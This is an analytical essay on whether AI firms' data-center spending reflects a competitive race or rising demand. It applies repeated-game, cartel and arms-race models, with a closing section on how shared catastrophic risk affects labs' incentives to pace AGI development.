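An invented example shows how underestimating competitors leads to a glut. Five cloud companies learn that there is room for 30 more data centers, and that any beyond that will lose money. If each company correctly predicts what the others will do, each builds six. If each foresees only half of what its rivals will build, it expects the other four to build five apiece and builds ten itself, so the industry ends up with 50 new data centers.

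These companies overbuild without racing. Each would have built fewer data centers if it had known its rivals' plans, whereas a firm in a prisoner's dilemma knows that its rivals are building and builds anyway. AI firms publish their budgets every quarter, which should limit this kind of mistake. But the published guidance mostly covers the current year, and the capacity that could cause a glut is due several years later.

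Asked in July how Microsoft would cope with an industry glut, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. Amy Hood, the finance chief, said that about two-thirds of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips, which it could stop ordering fairly quickly. It could also delay construction or leave finished buildings empty for a time.

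### Apple stayed out

If every large technology firm has to compete in AI, Apple should be suffering. Its capex fell from $12.7 billion in fiscal 2025 to $9 billion in fiscal 2026, less than 2% of its revenue, according to finanzen.at's *1 Stat That Makes Apple Hard to Ignore This December* (2026). Analysts had expected an increase to about $14.3 billion, although they underestimated the other firms' spending.

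聯合新聞網's *蘋果不跟牌！* (2025) reports that Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said in October 2025 that the company preferred to rent compute from partners instead of rushing to buy AI chips. Apple does build some servers, using chips of its own design. It also has a multiyear deal to use Google's Gemini models in Siri, according to Rallies' *Alphabet AI Cloud Rev Up 34% to $15.2B Drives $155B Backlog*. Part of Apple's AI spending therefore appears as running costs, and its capex understates how much compute it uses.

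Apple's revenue grew by 15% in fiscal 2026 to a record $479 billion, and its iPhone sales rose 17% in the last quarter (Mynavi News, *Apple 7〜9月期は12％増収、iPhone・Macがけん引 年末商戦期の見通しは予想下回る*, 2026). Apple generated about $136 billion of free cash flow, roughly twice as much as Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon combined (Mynet, *Wall Street'te Apple ayrışması! 136 milyar dolarlık nakit akışı*, 2026).

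Apple's approach has had drawbacks. The company postponed an improved Siri from 2025 to 2026. It now limits customers' use of features that run on servers and plans to charge heavy users for more. It also expects its profit margin to fall in the final quarter of 2026, mostly because of memory prices but partly because of cloud costs for Siri. A firm that rents computing capacity is exposed to a shortage, though it would benefit from a glut.

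Apple shows that a firm can prosper without joining the race to build compute if it earns its money elsewhere, as Apple does from phones. That doesn't mean Microsoft or Amazon could do the same, because they sell compute. Apple's restraint also didn't slow the industry down much, since the firms it rents from have to build the capacity it uses.

### Microsoft slowed down and then sped up

Microsoft is a better test because it competes directly with the firms that kept building. In early 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled some data center leases. In March they estimated that over six months it had abandoned projects totaling about two gigawatts in the United States and Europe. At Wachter and Wachter's working figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and equipment would have cost about $25 billion, more than a third of Microsoft's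 capex for the year to June 2025. Wachter and Wachter also cite an estimate more than three times as high.

The analysts' main explanation was that Microsoft had decided not to supply some of the compute OpenAI wanted for training. Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's compute that January. One reason Nadella later gave for turning such business away was that Microsoft didn't want to depend on demand for a single kind of service. He said that each time Microsoft declined, "the day after, I feel better" (CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*).

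Microsoft's rivals Google and Meta took over some of the capacity it gave up, Google abroad and Meta in the United States, according to TD Cowen. Microsoft's pause therefore did little to reduce industry-wide building. This fits a race, but in a market short of data centers, other tenants would have moved in even if nobody had been racing.

Microsoft's business didn't visibly suffer. Its cloud revenue grew 20% year over year in the first quarter of 2025 and 26% in the third, while its backlog grew from $315 billion to $392 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Shares in Oracle, which had taken on much of OpenAI's other business, fell 36% in roughly the first seven months of 2026 as investors worried about its cash flow.

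But Microsoft's restraint didn't last. By July 2026, it was adding a gigawatt of capacity in one quarter and aiming to double its total in two years, and it still couldn't meet demand. It could presumably have served more customers in 2026 with the two gigawatts it gave up. The episode suggests that a large cloud company can fall a little behind without losing its place in the market, which is evidence against a very decisive contest. We can't infer from it what would have happened to a firm that held back for several years.

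Low capex is also an imperfect sign of restraint. In July, Microsoft began spreading the cost of its buildings over 25 years instead of 15. As a result, more of its future data center leases will count as operating leases, which its capex figure leaves out. Its reported capex can therefore fall while it adds as much capacity as before.

### What would tell a race from demand growth?

One test would be how rivals' share prices react when a firm announces higher spending. In a contest, the firm's commitment lowers its rivals' expected profits, so their shares should fall. If the firm is spending more because demand for AI is rising across the industry, the announcement is good news for its rivals too, and their shares should rise. The largest firms report within the same few days, which makes the effects of each announcement hard to separate, so a surprise announcement between reporting dates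 would be more useful.

Figures on how labs divide their compute between serving customers and training models would also help. Labs serve customers in direct response to demand, but they train new models partly to stay ahead. If a lab's revenue doubled and its compute for each purpose also doubled, demand could explain the growth. If its training compute grew eightfold instead, most of the increase would be a bet on its future position. The distinction isn't perfect, since labs also train models to serve customers they expect to have later.

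The two explanations would be easier to tell apart if one lab took a clear lead. In most of the patent-race models, total spending then falls because followers cut back. If customer demand drives the spending, the total need not fall, because customers still need the compute and the leader or its cloud suppliers will build what the followers don't.

The most direct test will come if rents for AI chips fall below the cost of providing new ones. A firm that builds only to meet demand would then stop ordering chips, and Hood has said that Microsoft could do so quickly. If Microsoft kept ordering at the same pace, it would either believe the slump was temporary or have some reason to build other than its customers' orders. Its own demand forecasts could show which explanation was right. An overoptimistic firm would forecast a recovery, while a firm in a race might keep buying chips it expected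 to lose money on, because it feared losing more by falling behind.

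## Can firms hold back without an enforceable agreement?

A firm that races while its rivals hold back gains an advantage, but only until they respond. If firms expect to compete for many years, fear of that response can keep all of them from racing, even in a prisoner's dilemma and without an enforceable contract. Economists developed this argument for cartels, whose members can't sue each other for cheating, and political scientists applied it to rival states.

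### What a firm loses by breaking ranks

Suppose the two firms in the earlier invented example choose again every year, and the probability of a winner-take-most market is 0.8. In any year, a firm expects 108 if it races alone, 100 if both hold back, 60 if both race and 20 if it holds back alone. The discount factor is 0.9, so a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

Each firm holds back until the other races, then races every year after that. Mutual restraint is worth 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 to each firm. A firm that races first earns 108 that year. Both firms race from the next year on, which is worth 60 / (1 − 0.9) = 600 at that point, so the firm expects 108 + 0.9 × 600 = 648 in total. Compared with restraint, it gains 8 once and then loses 40 a year. The threat to race is believable because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too.

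Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* that in a game played once, only the order in which players rank the outcomes matters. When the game repeats, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. Here, restraint can last if the discount factor is at least (108 − 100) / (108 − 60), or one-sixth. Most firms are patient enough to have a much higher discount factor.

A "year" in this example stands for the time a rival needs to notice and respond. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) suggest in *Arms Races and Cooperation* that if each side can respond within a week, the rivalry is best treated as a new game every week. With the payoffs above, a firm would not be better off breaking ranks even if its rival took up to 17 years to respond. A slow response matters much more if the firm that breaks ranks can use the time to build a lead that its rival never closes.

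When the firms face this choice repeatedly, they are playing a different kind of game. The table compares two strategies, holding back until the rival races and racing from the start. Each cell lists Firm A's payoff first.

| | B holds back until A races | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back until B races** | 1,000, 1,000 | 560, 648 |
| **A races** | 648, 560 | 600, 600 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma in any one year, but repetition turns it into an assurance game, where both firms holding back and both racing are equilibria. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) makes the same observation about states. A firm should hold back if it sees at least a 10% chance that its rival will do the same, since it risks losing 40 for a chance of gaining 352. However, if each firm expects the other to race, both will still race.

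Firms in a deadlock would gain from a race, so they have no reason to hold back. Oye advises analysts who see a conflict to suspect deadlock before asking why the two sides failed to achieve a shared goal. That advice is sensible for AI too, because much of the new capacity already has customers.

### When breaking ranks could win a permanent lead

Now suppose that a firm that breaks ranks has a chance *w* of gaining a permanent lead worth 1,600. If it fails, it gets the ordinary race worth 600. It expects

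108 + 0.9 × [(1 − *w*) × 600 + *w* × 1,600] = 648 + 900*w*

This is more than 1,000 if *w* is above about 0.39. A rival can't punish a firm that has already won, so the threat of a race deters only a firm that expects to fail.

The firms may not know what the lead is worth. Suppose *w* is 0.3 and the lead is equally likely to be worth 600 (no better than an ordinary race) or 2,600. Its average value is still 1,600.

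| What the firms know about the lead | Value of breaking ranks | Value of lasting restraint |
|---|---|---|
| It is worth 600 or 2,600 | 918 | 1,000 |
| It is worth 600 | 648 | 1,000 |
| It is worth 2,600 | 1,188 | 1,000 |

Firms hold back while the returns on compute are uncertain, but start competing if they learn that the returns are high. A laboratory result or a competitor's sales figures could therefore start a race between two firms that had held back for years, even if neither had become less patient or less trusting.

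But the 1,000 in the first row assumes that the firms never learn the answer. If they expect to learn it next year, before they choose again, there is an even chance that they will race from then on, which is worth 600, or continue to hold back, which is worth 1,000. Restraint is then worth 100 + 0.9 × 800 = 820 today. Breaking ranks is worth 918, so the firms race now.

Delaying news of a lead's value until a known date doesn't help firms hold back. If they will get the news in five years, they will race in the final year before it arrives. Because they expect that race, they have little to protect in the previous year either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the present. Restraint can survive if the date is unpredictable, but in this example only if the chance of news is below about 8% a year. AI firms get some news about the value of a lead every quarter, although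 a single set of results rarely settles the question.

### How cartels handle a boom

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984) analyzes a similar problem for cartels. A member that undercuts the others gains sales this year, so it is most tempted when demand is high. It risks losing its share of the cartel's future profit, which depends on average demand. In a large enough boom, the gain from undercutting exceeds that loss.

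In an invented example, each of two firms can earn 50 at the cartel's price in an ordinary year and 200 in a boom, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole market and doubles its profit that year, but the cartel collapses and neither earns anything afterwards. Both firms discount the future heavily, so each values all its future cartel profits at only 1.2 times its profit in an average year.

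If the firms kept to the full cartel price, each would earn an average of 125 a year. Cheating would cost a firm 150, which is less than the 200 it would gain by cheating in a boom. The firms can keep the cartel together by lowering the price in booms until each earns only 75 in a boom. Their average profit then falls to 62.5 each, and a firm that cheated in a boom would gain 75 and lose 75.

If the firms can choose only between the full cartel price and open competition, they earn nothing in booms. Each firm then earns an average of just 25 a year, and cheating costs it 30. A firm can gain 50 by cheating in an ordinary year, so the cartel fails in ordinary years as well. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model too, firms that can't compromise collude in fewer conditions because they foresee the breakdowns.

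AI firms might compromise in the same way by building more after good news, but not as fast as they can. Suppose both firms build at half pace once they learn that the lead is worth 2,600. Each earns 80 a year, worth 800 in total. A firm that sped up would get a smaller head start, because its rival would already be building. If it earned 84 in the first year and had a 5% chance of the permanent lead, it would expect 714, which is less than 800, so the compromise would hold. The compromise would also make restraint easier to sustain before the news, because the firms would have less to fear from it. They could hold back even if the chance of news were up to about 50% a year, instead of up to 8%.

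The comparison with cartels is limited because a boom this year in Rotemberg and Saloner's model doesn't predict next year's demand, while good news about AI may apply to the next decade. If such news permanently doubled every payoff in the yearly game, firms would gain twice as much by starting a race but also lose twice as much from it, so restraint would be as stable as before. News of strong demand across the industry therefore needn't break restraint, but news that a lead would be more valuable, or easier to make permanent, could.

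The historical evidence on cartels is mixed. American car production rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the next year. Rotemberg and Saloner cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who found that competitive pricing fits the data for 1955, while collusive pricing fits the data for 1954 and 1956. They also point to the railroads between Chicago and New York, whose cartel worked worst in 1881, 1884 and 1885. The railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of wheat in each of those years, and no more than 4.1 million in any other year from 1880 to 1886.

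But a price war would have attracted wheat that usually went by ship across the Great Lakes, so high rail traffic doesn't show that the boom came first. The number of days the lakes were closed to shipping is a better measure, because the railroads couldn't influence it. The lakes were closed longest in 1881, as the theory requires, but they were closed for equally long in 1883, when the cartel held, and 1884, when it didn't. A broader study of American manufacturing, *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, found that prices in industries with high profit margins tended more than others to move against the business cycle, which fits the model. It found little sign of price wars among concentrated industries in either booms or recessions.

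### When rivals can't tell what the building is for

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm knows whether the other has stopped holding back. In practice, a firm may not be able to tell whether a rival's new data center is meant to serve existing customers or is part of a bid for the lead.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others sell. When the price is low, somebody may have cheated or demand may be weak. The members can still deter cheating by competing for a while whenever the price falls below a set level, and then returning to restraint. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war is caused by weak demand. The firms have to carry out these price wars anyway, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

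In the two-firm example, suppose each year brings a 10% chance of a false alarm, in which ordinary building looks like a bid for the lead. If a firm actually bids for the lead, the chance of an alarm is 50%. The table compares two responses to an alarm, with permanent leads left aside for now.

| Response to an alarm | Value of restraint | Gain from breaking ranks | Average cost of breaking ranks |
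|---|---|---|---|
| Race for good | 811 | 8 | 76 |
| Race for one year | 967 | 8 | 13 |

Both responses deter a firm from bidding for the lead, but racing permanently makes each mistake much more expensive. If firms sometimes misread each other, a short response is therefore better, as long as it costs a firm that does bid for the lead more than the firm gains. If rivals detected such a bid only 30% of the time, one year of racing would no longer be enough to deter it, but two years would. If rivals couldn't tell a bid for the lead from ordinary building, no response of any length would deter it.

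False alarms do more damage if a firm can win a permanent lead. With a 30% chance of a lead worth 1,600, firms that could see everything held back, because restraint was worth 1,000 and defecting 918. With the alarms above, even the threat of a permanent race isn't enough to make them hold back. Restraint is worth 811 and defecting about 984, because a firm that tries for the lead and fails may also escape notice.

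Jervis describes the same difficulty with weapons, few of which are easy to classify as offensive or defensive. Tanks helped Germany conquer France in 1940, but well-placed French tanks could have stopped the invasion. If states could build arms that protected their own territory and were useless for attack, each could make itself safer without frightening its neighbors. Peaceful states would recognize each other by what they built, and would get some warning if one of them began planning an attack.

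AI chips are closer to tanks than to fortresses because the same chips can often serve customers one week and train a new model the next. A rival that inspected a data center would learn only how it was being used at the time. Arms control offers a partial answer, which is to look at the amount instead of the type. Jervis notes that states become alarmed when another acquires more than it seems to need for defense, or builds transport links with no commercial value. A firm could likewise compare a rival's computing capacity with orders from the rival's customers. Google's backlog of signed contracts explains much of its building, but it would be harder to explain why an AI lab had ordered several times as much compute as its sales could justify.

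Such inferences can also mislead. At a naval conference in 1930, Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the United States insisted on 60%. Japan's spokesman concluded that the Americans wanted to keep the ability to attack. Jervis thinks states often misjudge each other because they underestimate how threatening they look, and so take a rival's precautions as proof of hostility. A firm that sees its own data centers as a response to demand may similarly misread its rivals' data centers as aggression.

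### How much trust does restraint require?

In the one-off game with *p* at 0.5, a firm should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do so. If the game repeats every year with a discount factor of 0.9, a likelihood of less than 3% is enough. The threshold is lower because a firm that wrongly trusts its rival loses 10 in the first year and can then start racing too, while a firm that races when its rival would have held back gives up many years of mutual restraint.

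This tolerance disappears if a year's delay can leave a firm permanently behind. With the payoffs for *p* = 0.8, if a firm that races alone has a 30% chance of a permanent lead worth 1,600, which leaves its rival with 200, the trust needed for restraint rises from 10% to 64%. If firms can respond sooner, so that the chance of a permanent lead is only 10%, the trust needed falls to 22%.

Jervis recommends two ways to reduce the harm from misplaced trust. Inspection gives each side earlier warning of cheating, and dividing a large exchange into small steps limits what either side can lose before it notices. AI firms publish their capital spending every quarter, which gives their rivals a form of inspection that states seldom had. But the firms commit themselves in large steps, through contracts that can run for many years.

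Firms may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favored building after comparing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built. He never mentioned the case in which neither built. AI executives who compare the risks of underinvesting and overinvesting similarly omit mutual restraint if they take their rivals' spending as given.

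### How a few committed racers can start a race

Firms that want to hold back may still race if they suspect that a rival doesn't want to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two players who choose once, at the same time, whether to arm. Each knows its own preferences but not the other's. Nearly all possible players would prefer that neither armed, but a few would arm whatever the other did. Baliga and Sjöström found that under some conditions both players are certain to arm, however rare such players are.

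Suppose that in the one-off spending game, each firm privately estimates the probability that the market is winner-take-most, and that its estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.68. A firm races regardless of its rival only if its estimate is above two-thirds, and the chance of that is about 5%. But a firm with an estimate just below two-thirds will race if it sees a 5% chance that its rival will, so the chance that a firm races rises to about 12%. Firms with slightly lower estimates then race too, which raises the chance to 23%, then 36%, then 51%, and eventually 100%. Both firms race, although each would probably have held back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

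Firms reason through all these steps before either has built anything. A firm can therefore start racing even if its rival has done nothing suspicious and it believes the rival is very unlikely to be a committed racer.

Whether the fear spreads depends on how many firms are already close to racing. If the estimates range from 0.20 to 0.68 instead, each firm's chance of racing settles at about 17%. Firms with an estimate below 0.4 hold back even if they are sure their rival will build, and there are enough of them to stop the fear from spreading. Baliga and Sjöström leave out such players because every state in their model would rather arm than face an armed rival unarmed. That assumption is reasonable for states, but a firm may be confident enough of keeping its customers to let a rival overspend.

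Repeated play also slows the spread by reducing how much trust each firm needs. But there are more than two firms. If each firm is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, a firm with four rivals has only a 66% chance that all four will. Firms that respond to one offender by racing also punish the firms that kept their word. Oye concludes that cooperation generally becomes harder as the number of players grows.

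### Can talk help?

Promises of restraint between rivals would seem useless if no one can enforce them. Every firm wants its rival to hold back, including a firm that intends to race, so all of them have a reason to promise restraint.

Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can nevertheless reduce the chance of a race from certainty to almost zero, if committed racers are rare enough. Their explanation uses three types of player:

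- A very tough player will race whatever happens, and sounds peaceful to keep its rival from racing.
- A normal player has little wish to race, and sounds peaceful for the same reason.
- A fairly tough player mainly wants to do whatever its rival does. It sounds aggressive, which makes its rival more likely to race but leaves it in no doubt about what the rival will do.

A peaceful message is then informative because the fairly tough players don't send it. Once those players are identified, nearly all the others are normal, so they can trust each other.

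Talk can help firms hold back only if most of them are in an assurance game. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, every player races whatever the others do, so talk changes nothing. Sundar Pichai's remark that underinvesting is the greater risk would count as an aggressive message in this model, and most AI executives have spoken in similar terms. But they were talking to investors, who may want to hear it for other reasons, so rivals can learn less from these remarks than the model implies.

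Governments have had mixed results with peaceful messages. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which neither Britain nor Germany would build battleships the following year, but Germany refused. In 1935, Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of the size of Britain's, but Hitler had no intention of keeping his promises. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that both sides may have been sincere in 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests.

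### What past arms races suggest

Downs and colleagues studied arms races from the 19th and 20th centuries that did not end in war. They compared how well a state could slow a race by acting alone, by negotiating, or by bargaining tacitly, where each side responds to what the other does instead of what it says. They considered how well each approach could work when states have different preferences and are unsure about each other.

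They distinguish four sources of uncertainty, all with counterparts among AI firms. A rival may misrepresent its plans, as a lab might do to raise money. A firm may have poor information about what its rival is building, or it may misinterpret good information. Finally, the rival's leaders may not fully control what their side does. For example, a cloud company that wanted to hold back would still have to deliver the capacity it had promised its tenants, who might be racing.

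A state that acts alone can try to make itself less vulnerable instead of matching its rival's weapons. Downs and colleagues show that this may not slow the race. If one state's defenses make each enemy weapon 10% less effective, the enemy might buy fewer weapons because each achieves less, or more because it needs more to achieve the same result. Similarly, if a cloud company ties its customers to long contracts, a rival might stop spending to win them over, or might spend more because each one is harder to win.

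The evidence that tacit bargaining works comes mainly from the Cold War. Downs and colleagues cite research by Russell Leng, who found that tactics based on reciprocity worked between the United States and the Soviet Union. They also reproduce Samuel Huntington's list of eight arms races that didn't end in war. Seven of these had ended by the time they wrote, after lasting six to 26 years. But avoiding war is a low standard for restraint, because states can spend heavily for decades without fighting. One of the seven is the naval race between Britain and Germany, which Huntington dates from 1898 to 1912, two years before the countries went to war.

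AI firms would have to stop a race that has already begun. In the two-firm example, a firm that stops racing for a year to see whether its rival follows gives up 40. If the rival follows, restraint is worth 1,000 from the next year instead of 600, so pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above 11%. If the pause also gives the rival a 30% chance of a permanent lead, which would again leave the firm with 200, the chance that the rival follows has to be above 59%.

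The rival must also recognize the pause as an offer to slow down together. Google and Meta took over some of the capacity that Microsoft gave up in early 2025. That precedent is discouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether rivals would reciprocate, because Google and Meta had no reason to think that Microsoft was inviting them to slow down or that it would speed up again if they didn't.

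## Does a shared risk of disaster make firms slow down?

In most of the games so far, a firm could at worst lose its money or its market. But some AI researchers and executives fear that a lab racing to build very capable AI could lose control of it, or cause some other disaster that ruins every firm, including those that held back. Winning the race might then be worth less than nothing. Economists who have modeled the question disagree about whether even a large danger would make firms slow down.

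These models mostly concern how fast firms use compute for research, not how much they buy. Pacing means advancing AI capabilities more slowly than possible, however much compute a firm owns. A lab could pace its research and still order as many chips as before, because it could use them to serve customers. A shared danger could therefore slow AI development without reducing capital spending.

Much of this work starts from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016). In their model, each team gives up some of its capability for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and the more it gave up, the more likely its AI is to be safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than that of a rival so desperate to win that it gives up nothing for safety. The leader can give up almost 0.3 and still win, which leaves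 about a 70% chance of disaster. If its lead is only 0.1, the chance is about 90%.

### When holding back gives no protection

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a shared disaster doesn't deter a race, however bad the disaster would be. Tan's players are two states, but the argument works for any two rivals that would suffer from the same disaster. Either can pay *I* to deploy a very capable AI first. With probability π (no longer a profit), the AI is safe and worth *V*, and the follower gets a share *S* of that value. Otherwise, each player loses *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

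Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player prefers leading to following if the first payoff is larger than the second. The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is in both, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better whenever

*V* > *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π]

and *D* has no effect on this threshold.

In an invented example, deploying costs 100, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets none of the AI's value, and each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster. Leading is better than following if the AI is worth more than 125, but the leader expects a profit only if it is worth more than 375. If it is worth 200, the leader expects to lose 140 and the follower expects to lose 200. A player that is sure its rival will deploy should therefore go first, even though it expects a loss. If each player would instead lose 2,000 in a disaster,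 the expected losses rise to 340 and 400, and leading is still better by 60.

Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, 125 to 375 in the example, the "suicide region". Doubling the damage from the disaster extends it to 625. In Tan's model, a player that waits still suffers the disaster when its rival deploys, whereas under nuclear deterrence a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its rival doesn't either.

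This argument holds even if a disaster would hurt some firms more than others. Each firm compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower, so the loss cancels out whether the firm is large or small.

A cost that only the leader bears does deter it from leading. If the leader alone also had to pay 1,000 after a disaster, it would expect to lose 340 by leading and 200 by following, so it would rather follow. For an AI worth 200, any such penalty above 300 would be enough. Tan calculates that a penalty of 2*D* would make the leader wait until deploying was worthwhile for the two players together. The penalty has to cover both players' losses because, without it, neither loss affects the leader's choice. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the value would have the same effect in this example.

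The cost of deploying is also private. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the threshold for leading from 125 to 250, while doubling the cost of the disaster leaves the threshold unchanged, so a firm in this position would respond more to the price of a data center than to the danger of a disaster.

A greater danger can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a player believes its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance. It expects that leading would reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 100 to it. That covers the cost of deploying, so it would rather lead even if the AI earned nothing. If both players believed this about themselves, both would hurry. Tan sees similar reasoning in statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

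Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that somebody will deploy soon. In the example with an AI worth 200, both players would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing 140 or 200. A player that trusted its rival to hold back would therefore hold back too, which makes this an assurance game. Suppose a coin toss decides who leads if both try to deploy at once. Each player should then hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 82% likely to deploy. Doubling the loss from the disaster raises that threshold to 92%. A larger disaster therefore makes it easier for a player to hold back, unless the player is certain its rival will deploy, in which case the size makes no difference.

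In RAND's two-country model, too, the shared danger can deter a country from racing only if its rival holds back. Tan argues that the model describes players who haven't started racing yet.

### Why firms might race for a prize worth less than nothing

With enough competitors, firms can end up in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that all of them would rather cancel. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed, so the chance of disaster rises. Each firm expects to gain from AGI's arrival if the number of firms is below a critical level, but above that level each expects to lose and still races.

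An invented example shows how this can happen. AGI is worth 900 to the firm that builds it safely, and a disaster would cost every firm 300. The chance of disaster is 20% with two firms, 35% with three and 50% with four.

| Number of firms | Chance of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 300 |
| 3 | 35% | 90 |
| 4 | 50% | −37.5 |

With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one left the race, the other three would go on, and it would still face a 35% chance of losing 300. It would expect to lose 105 by leaving and 37.5 by staying, so it stays. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). She said a firm suffers from a catastrophe whether or not it is in the market, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

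This could explain why some heads of AI labs warn about the technology while investing billions of dollars in it. Their behavior doesn't show that they expect to lose from AGI, since a lab that thought the risk was small would invest too.

Additional resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the chance of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both safety and speed. A limit on compute could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry, even though it would slow the firms down.

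### When slowing down reduces the risk

A firm has more reason to slow down if doing so makes a disaster less likely. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1. The *safety threshold* is how capable AI can become without danger, given existing safety research and how well institutions have prepared. It rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1.

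The risk depends only on the more capable firm's AI. There is no risk while that AI is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, *λ*, is the rate at which disasters happen, and it may increase as the AI moves further above the threshold. At maximum speed, a firm's own progress raises its profit by *α* a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by *β* a year.

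If the hazard is the same everywhere above the threshold, the outcome depends on where *λ* falls:

- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*):** the firms race, and they can't sustain permanent pacing.
- **Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α*:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

The lower boundary is the extra profit growth both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is smaller than that, each firm prefers a race despite the danger, so they are in a deadlock. The upper boundary is the growth the leading firm gives up by slowing to the speed of the threshold. If the hazard is larger than that, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does. Between the two boundaries, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

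In an invented example, the threshold rises at half the firms' maximum speed, *α* is 30% and *β* is 25%. The boundaries are then hazards of 2.5% and 15% a year. The table, which uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas and a discount rate of 10%, gives the value of each path as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit. The last column shows how long two equally capable firms that are already above the threshold would both be willing to pause while safety catches up.

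| Hazard per year | Possible outcomes | Value of racing forever | Value of pacing forever | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing | 16.7 | 13.3 | – |
| 5% | Racing or pacing | 10.0 | 13.3 | 4.6 years |
| 10% | Racing or pacing | 6.7 | 13.3 | 8.0 years |
| 20% | Pacing | 4.0 | 13.3 | 9.0 years |

At a hazard of 5%, the firms would pause for four years if safety research needed that long, but not for six. Once they are too far above the threshold, they keep racing because the lost growth and continuing danger during a pause would outweigh its benefit to them. Firms that start pacing early are therefore more likely to keep doing so than firms that wait until the danger is obvious.

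Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold rises at 80% of their maximum speed instead of 50%, the boundaries fall to 1% and 6%. But when the hazard rises steadily with the distance above the threshold, the firms can still end up racing even if safety advances at nearly their maximum speed.

The firms in this model count only their own lost profits. Those profits could be a small part of the harm from a real disaster, so firms might race even when the risk of disaster is higher than society would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about others' losses.

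Tan reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh because their models make different assumptions about what happens when a firm holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so holding back doesn't change the chance of disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader reduces the danger as soon as it slows, and its rival may also slow after catching up. Tan's logic still applies there to a follower, and to either of two equally capable firms if the other always races. Such a firm can't reduce the danger by slowing, because the other firm determines how far AI is above the threshold.

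Several AI labs are close to the frontier, so if the leader slowed down, another lab could soon take its place. The real race therefore resembles Tan's unless the other labs slow down too.

Some of the labs' leaders have said they would favor slowing down if their rivals did too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if all his competitors joined, and he answered "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes these remarks as evidence that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. If the two men meant what they said, their labs are in the middle range, where whether firms slow down depends on whether they trust their rivals to do the same.

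### How much should firms know about each other?

A firm that learns about its rival's progress late can't respond in time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider labs that develop models internally and reveal them only at deployment. A lab that secretly speeds up can use the delay to build a lead that its rival never closes. If the threshold rises at half the maximum speed, a one-year delay gives the lab a lead equal to six months of development at full speed.

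With the numbers above, the firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 5% only if the delay is less than about 2.6 years. At a hazard of 3%, the limit is about six months. If the hazard is below the lower boundary, firms can't sustain pacing even with a very short delay, and if it is above the upper boundary, they can sustain it with any delay. A lab could strengthen the incentive to pace by letting outside evaluators see its internal models, since a rival could then react sooner.

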